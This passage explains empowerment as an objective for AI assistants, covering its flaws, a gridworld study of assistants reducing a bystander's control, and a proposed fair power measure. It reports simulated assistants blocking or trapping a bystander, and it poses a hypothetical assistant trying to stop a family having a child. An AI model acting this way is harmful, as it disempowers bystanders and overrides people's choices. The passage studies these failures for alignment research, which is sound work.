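Empowerment counts a person's options regardless of how much she cares about them. Suppose an assistant has time to offer her a choice of two drinks or of eight cup colours, but not both. She doesn't care about the colour and would pick one at random. Her choice of colour would carry three bits and her choice of drink at most one, so an assistant that maximises empowerment would offer her the colours and pick the drink itself.

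She may also want fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child, which leaves them with fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised their empowerment might try to stop them from having the child. A dieter who asks the assistant to take the cake away is asking for less control over what he eats later. To help him, the assistant has to know that he would rather lose weight, so it again has to work out what he wants.

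Giving one person more control can also leave someone else with less. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed an assistant on a small grid with its user and a bystander. The user and the bystander each had places to reach, and the assistant could move boxes into or out of their way. The researchers trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less control than with an assistant that moved at random.

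| What the assistant can do | Assistant that empowers the user | Assistant that infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Others left the bystander shut in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The large difference in the last row may come from the empowerment estimate, which assumed that the bystander moved at random. The assistant therefore already allowed for interruptions and had less reason to prevent them. An assistant that increased the combined empowerment of both people gave the bystander more control in about half of the layouts where the original assistant had reduced it, but the user earned significantly less.

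Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective that covers everyone affected and gives the most weight to those with the least power. They also object that mutual information doesn't measure whether people can achieve their goals. Their alternative considers every goal $g$ that a person might have and calculates the probability $C_g$ that she would achieve it, with a discount for delay. With the setting they recommend, her power is

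$$\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,2}$$

If there are four goals, she has two bits of power when she can achieve whichever she likes with certainty, and none when she has only an even chance of achieving each one. The measure still gives the eight cup colours a higher score than the two drinks, unless the designer leaves colours off the list of goals.

Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested the objective in practice. Their assistant doesn't have to know which goal a person has, but it needs a model of how she would pursue each goal on a list of possible goals, including those she has never had. Without that model, it can't tell whether an open door gives her more power or whether she would walk past it.
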